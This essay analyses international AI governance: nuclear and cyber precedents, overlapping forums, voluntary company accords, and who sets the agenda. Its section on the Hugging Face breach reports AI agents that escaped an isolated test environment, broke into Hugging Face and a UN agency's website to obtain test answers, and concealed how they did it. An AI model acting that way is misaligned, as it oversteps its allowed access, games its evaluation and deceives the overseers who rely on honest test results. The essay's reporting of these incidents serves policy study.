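It also treats the relationship as a single decision, although governments deal with each other for years. If a breach is always discovered and ends cooperation for good, the loss of future benefits can deter cheating without a formal penalty. With the payoffs in the table, that loss is a sufficient deterrent if each state values the next period at least half as much as the present one. It is not sufficient if one period of racing gives a state a lead that the other can never close.

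Binding rules are hard to negotiate because companies build the models, more than two states are involved, and states would first have to agree on what counts as racing. Inspections can also reveal the secrets that the inspected state most wants to protect, so Washington and Beijing would have reason to resist strong inspections even if both intended to comply.

### What carries over from nuclear inspections

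The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the usual model for a body that could check AI development. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 to call for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly count nuclear material. States declare how much enriched uranium and plutonium they hold and where, and inspectors check the declarations using measurements, cameras and seals. If material is missing, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

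Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI. They are physical objects, few companies can make them, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express by an Indian defence and technology adviser, proposes IAEA-type checks based on monitoring computing power, and only for the most capable systems. But chips are a poorer measure of danger than plutonium. The same chips can run a hospital's software or train a model that finds security flaws, and better methods keep reducing the number needed. Once a model exists, someone can copy it onto a disk, and counting chips will not show where it went.

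The International Atomic Energy Agency's permanent technical staff would work well for an AI body, and so would its bargain of helping countries with peaceful nuclear technology while checking that they do not divert it to weapons. An AI body could offer governments testing expertise or access to models in return for inspections, which might attract the countries that joined WAICO for training and technology.

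In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the activities it declared. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted stronger rules that let inspectors visit undeclared sites in states that agree to them. An AI agency that began by inspecting declared data centres would also miss undeclared ones at first.

The comparison's greatest weakness is political. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency would mainly need to inspect the United States and China, because most frontier developers are there. A better precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. By then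 both countries had large arsenals, and neither expected to win the arms race in the next few years.

### What carries over from the cyber talks

Talks on cyber conflict resemble talks on AI more closely, since both concern software, private companies and attacks whose origin is hard to prove. The Indian Express column traces them from 2004, when a UN group of government experts first met. In 2015 the group agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including that states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure, should report software flaws responsibly and should help when another state asks.

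The norms had limited force. In December 2015, five months after a group including Russia agreed to them, hackers cut power to part of Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

The next round of expert talks broke down in 2017 over how the law of war applies to cyberattacks. In 2018 the UN General Assembly set up two parallel groups, one that Russia had proposed and one that the United States backed. Both reaffirmed the eleven norms in 2021. A permanent forum has since replaced them, but there are still no binding rules.

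According to the column, consensus norms are possible only when the main adversaries take part, and AI changes too fast for another process lasting more than ten years. The cyber talks also produced a directory of officials in each country whom others can contact during an incident. Diplomats working on AI could copy it, which would give smaller states something like the channel that Washington and Beijing have planned for themselves.

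The approach used in cyber diplomacy may be enough for reporting incidents and agreeing on common terms, which depend more on trust and habit than on inspectors. A limit on AI capabilities would need something closer to nuclear inspections, because a state would gain by cheating.

### Too many forums

Governments that want an AI agreement can choose among the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD, the summit series, WAICO and direct talks. Political scientists call such a set of overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy a regime complex.

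In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that a loosely linked set of institutions can be more flexible than a single treaty. Different groups can handle the problems that suit them, and failure in one forum need not stop work in another. AI diplomacy gives this argument some support. The testing network compares methods without China, the UN panel reaches countries that have no testing bodies, and the EU enforces its own law while discussions continue in the G20.

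Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful states benefit from fragmented international law because they can move to a friendlier forum whenever a rule becomes inconvenient, while weaker states struggle to build coalitions across many separate negotiations. This describes American and Chinese behaviour on AI fairly well, since both have used the UN when it suited them and built their own groups outside it, Pax Silica and WAICO respectively.

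Smaller states can also choose between the groups, and Kazakhstan belongs to both. Having separate groups makes it harder to reach agreements that need everyone to accept the same definition or inspector. If WAICO and the testing network adopted different tests for whether a model is dangerous, a developer could pass whichever was easier, and a later treaty would have to reconcile them.

The Indian Express column proposes accepting several layers of governance and connecting them. National law would bind developers where they operate, while governments would agree internationally on capability thresholds, incident reports and shared scientific facts. This seems more realistic than a single treaty, but it would still depend on binding law in the United States and China.

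### First steps towards law, or substitutes for it

Supporters of declarations argue that binding law often begins with a voluntary text. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 led to two binding covenants, although these did not enter into force until 1976. In a smaller example from AI, the Council of Europe convention defines an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD's voluntary principles, and the EU AI Act uses a similar definition. Governments therefore did not have to negotiate a definition from scratch when they wrote law.

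The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul are stronger evidence that voluntary commitments can shape law. Signatories to the EU's code of practice now commit to having such a framework, and a 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish theirs and report serious incidents. The voluntary promises gave legislators a working example, and some companies had already done much of what the law would require.

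Critics reply that a declaration can also reduce the pressure to pass laws. A government that has hosted a summit can tell voters that it has acted, and companies can point to their promises when anyone proposes a statute. Britain has announced AI legislation several times without passing any on frontier models. In the autumn of 2026 Trump presented a voluntary accord in which companies promised internal monitoring, outside auditors and independent board oversight. The Indian Express column reports that he called the pledges "morally binding", which does not make them enforceable in court.

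The record since 2023 supports each argument in some cases. Voluntary commitments became law when they were fairly precise and a legislature with power over developers took them up, as happened in Brussels and California. Commitments that no such legislature took up faded, including the risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul.

The EU now hopes Washington will be easier to persuade. It renewed its push for a global pact after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen saw working with Congress as an opening but expected it to take time. Congress could pass a national law on frontier models, though Trump could veto it. A formal treaty would depend on him even more, because the president negotiates treaties,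 and it would also need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

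## Who sets the agenda: governments, companies, scientists and incidents

Any treaty on frontier AI would probably center on demands that governments did not invent. Four of them recur in official texts since 2023: testing models before release, reporting incidents, setting capability thresholds and keeping AI under human control. Companies, researchers and one serious accident helped bring these demands to governments' attention. Washington and Beijing, however, hold most of the power to keep a subject out of negotiations.

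### Where the four demands came from

Testing for dangerous abilities began inside AI companies and among a small circle of researchers around them. In early 2023 OpenAI let an outside non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, test GPT-4 before its release. That July seven American companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their systems internally and externally before release. The field was still so small that *Coordinated Pausing*, published that autumn by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, could cite only one introductory paper on the subject besides the companies' own accounts. It also cited a survey of 51 experts, in which 98% agreed that laboratories trying to build human-level AI should run such tests, and 93% thought they should pause development if the tests found sufficiently dangerous abilities. The G7's Hiroshima code, issued in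 October 2023, included testing but not a pause.

Regulators took up incident reporting earlier. Aviation authorities have long collected reports of near misses, and in 2020 researchers suggested that AI developers share their failures too. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and campaign groups, opened a public incident database that November. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 included a duty to report serious incidents, two and a half years before the G7 code.

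Companies have the strongest claim to having put capability thresholds on the agenda. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stricter safeguards to higher levels of AI capability, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar frameworks by May 2024. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the commitments companies made in Seoul that month drew on all three. Ministers at the same summit planned thresholds of their own. More than a year later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still described defining them as a key next step for the summit series.

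Human control is the oldest of the four. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might be unable to interfere in time with a machine that worked faster than they did. In 2017 researchers meeting at Asilomar in California included human control among 23 principles for AI. In May 2019 the OECD adopted principles that included safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". The G20, including the United States and China, adopted principles based on them a month later.

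Human control has since acquired several meanings. In 2019 it mostly meant that a person could override a decision, such as one about a loan. Biden and Xi applied it to nuclear weapons. The UN's scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. A government can endorse human control without specifying a meaning, which helps explain why the phrase appears in so many texts.

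| Demand | Early proposal | First intergovernmental text | Where it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Researchers and American companies, 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | EU, for the most capable models; China, for public AI services, with most attention to content |
| Incident reporting | Researchers, 2020; European Commission, 2021 | G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | EU and California |
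| Capability thresholds | Anthropic, September 2023 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | California makes large developers publish their own; the EU relies mainly on a computing threshold |
| Human control | Wiener, 1960; Asilomar principles, 2017 | OECD principles, May 2019 | EU, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 |

These are the earliest clear versions, and vaguer ones may well be older. The human control row leaves out the separate UN talks on autonomous weapons. The United States briefly had a binding rule of its own. Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their test results, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

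Neither the order of events nor a count of shared ideas can prove influence. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) analysed 13 texts by international and European bodies, six of them by hand. Those six contained 75 distinct concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. The EU AI Act had the most, with 59, and the OECD recommendation had 39. But two texts can share an idea because one copied the other, both borrowed it from a third source, or it was obvious, so the overlap does not show whose ideas prevailed.

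Attendance is also a poor measure of influence. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) distinguishes levels of involvement, from observing a summit to drafting its text. Outsiders seldom see the drafts, so the best evidence of influence is often a participant's account of who wrote what.

### The advantage of writing first

A company that already has a safety policy can show officials a working example, and that example reflects the company's assumptions. In the thresholds companies published after the Seoul summit, each company decides what level of risk is unacceptable. California's 2025 law requires large developers to disclose their thresholds and follow their published policies, but still lets them set the thresholds themselves.

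An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down and undergo yearly outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The law he signed a year later does not require audits or a shutdown capability. Company lobbying is probably part of the reason, though Newsom also argued that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost without regard to how people used them.

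Companies have a smaller formal role at the UN. The American resolution of 2024 "invites" them and other groups to contribute to governance, whereas the Chinese one is addressed mainly to states, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Each resolution matches how its government deals with companies at home.

### The White House accord

Company influence was most visible on 29 September 2026, when six company leaders and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

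1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

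All of these reports go to the company's own board. None of the four layers calls for a company to notify a government of an incident, and none sets a threshold or delays a release. Zuckerberg told reporters that the company leaders had drafted the principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies were already doing some of what the accord covers, or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

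The signatories acknowledged that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws", but Trump had promised that same day not to limit the technology. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said events had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI legislation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing.

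Self-policing has worked reasonably well in at least one dangerous industry. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American power companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and it is generally thought to have raised standards. But those inspections were backed by a federal regulator with the power to close a plant, and the accord has no similar backing.

### Whether companies want rules that suit them

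Some companies have asked for more than the accord. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. The law would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The Next Web reported that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit.

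David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. The charge has some merit, because a large company can afford compliance staff that a start-up cannot. Some of Anthropic's other requests would also hurt its competitors. Amodei has pushed for tighter chip controls on China, and Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's call for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". Duball reported that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Clear federal rules could make those claims easier to predict.

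The charge applies less well to the waiting period and the power to block training, because both would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The leading companies also disagree about the rules they want. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later that the measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable. If companies choose the measure, each has a reason to prefer one that favors its own methods, so a government that adopted such limits would need its own experts to judge it.

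King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. He had gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts private policy discussions, then ran confidential talks on the text. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the principles call for prudence in frontier AI development, human accountability and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens, but do not prescribe a system of regulation. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch, The National reported.

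The talks were private, so outsiders cannot tell who asked for which words. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". That wording could suit a developer well. When a model escapes during an internal test, there is no deployer to share the blame, and the developer can argue that nobody foresaw the escape.

### Scientists, campaigners and company staff

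Scientists have often asked for more than governments would accept. At the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, in October 2023, Chinese and Western researchers asked governments to register models above a capability threshold, track incidents and require independent audits. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed their red lines, and in Venice that September they called for an international body to prepare for AI emergencies. Its members would adopt a few basic measures, such as registering models and agreeing on warning signs that trigger action.

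Parts of the Beijing statement resemble later official texts. Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers in Seoul named self-replication and deception as severe risks. But the G7 code had mentioned self-replication the previous October, so the Beijing statement can hardly be the only source. The researchers probably had more influence through the advice they were already giving governments than through the statement. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the dialogues, was writing the first International AI Safety Report at the time.

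Maria Ressa, the Nobel laureate who now co-chairs the UN panel, announced the Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable limits to the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. With less than four weeks left, governments have not done so. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety, but no summit declaration has included a ban.

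Employees of the AI companies asked for much less in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, and got more attention. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The early signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatories, according to Willison.

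*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), uses LinkedIn staff numbers to estimate that about one in ten Anthropic employees had signed the letter by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google. It also quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, who thought the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz replied that cautious wording was needed to get so many signatures.

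OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore weak evidence that staff acted independently of their employers, but better evidence that competitors fear the same thing, since the signatories wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone.

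Warnings from company staff reached at least one head of government, Norway's Jonas Gahr Støre, who helped launch the Call for Control in September. The institution it proposes is the closest any group of governments has come to what the employees requested in their letter. They addressed that request to the Trump administration, which has not taken it up.

### The Hugging Face breach

A week before the employees' letter, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. The test measured their hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards deliberately reduced, in an environment meant to be isolated. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them from its systems, all without being told to. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and had reported it to the police before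 OpenAI connected it to the test.

Later investigations found that agents had been probing Hugging Face since May and had tried to conceal how they found the answers, according to Arab News' *Why has the AI race reached the UN Security Council?*. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period the UN's scientific panel examined, dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported.

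Safety researchers had long predicted that policymakers would act only after an accident, a "Three Mile Island for AI" (Fortune, 2026). Officials reacted quickly, but mostly by asking for things they or others already wanted. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for compulsory independent testing, disclosure of incidents and international cooperation, The National (2026) reported. Alabama opened an investigation, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). In September the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state laws on frontier AI called such behaviour by AI models a "warning shot" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Although they had passed laws themselves, they urged the laboratories to slow down together.

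The UN's panel used the breach most deliberately. It released its brief unedited on 21 September so that leaders arriving for the General Assembly could read it, according to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). Two days before the Security Council's debate, the panel also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of "collective security", which is the Council's responsibility.

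Days after that debate, UN Trade and Development revealed that OpenAI had told it about a similar problem, in which a model targeted the agency's statistics website more than 16,000 times between April and June. The agency lost no confidential data but called for mandatory reporting, according to Arete News' *OpenAI 'rogue AI' incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026).

The breach probably advanced incident reporting more than any other demand. In the following three months, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up an incident channel, the Paris Call's signatories promised early warnings, and Trump's task force told developers to report security incidents. The calls for a slower pace are harder to credit to the breach, because Anthropic had asked on 4 June for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for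 global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). The breach did give that demand a wider audience.

The right remedy also remained unsettled. Trump favored self-policing, and the accord's line on hacking seems to respond to the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argued against secrecy, saying that defenders everywhere needed broad access to AI.

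### Keeping an issue off the table

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that powerful people can win open arguments and also confine public debate to questions that do not threaten them. This distinction applies to agenda-setting in AI diplomacy, where a king, a company's staff or a small country can raise an issue, but only a state whose consent matters can exclude one.

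The United States and China have kept chip controls out of their talks on AI incidents. The Bletchley Declaration does not address military AI, and the UN's panel has no remit to consider it, which suits several armies. Two chief executives raised the pacing of AI development at the Security Council, but Trump had ruled out limits the day before. A week later he explained his reluctance to cooperate much with China: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

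Blocking a decision is harder in a forum that votes. The General Assembly appointed the UN's scientific panel over American opposition. In November 2023, weeks after Bletchley, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the AI Act's planned duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct. The European Parliament refused, and the eventual compromise kept binding duties. American companies cannot veto EU laws, but they can keep a model off the European market or decline to sign the EU's code of practice, as Meta did.

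Companies can also keep facts from governments. Hugging Face announced the intrusion about a week before OpenAI did, but the public did not learn that OpenAI's models were responsible until OpenAI said so. Britain's institute still sees unreleased models only when their developers agree.

Proposals that disappear without a public fight are the hardest to trace. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the Paris summit, had called for three initiatives there: a €500 million fund for public interest AI, a scheme to finance computing power in developing countries, and a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. The summit launched a public interest platform, but its statement does not include a World AI Organization, and the public record does not show who dropped the idea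 or why. China's organisation in Shanghai has almost the same name but no published power to set binding standards.
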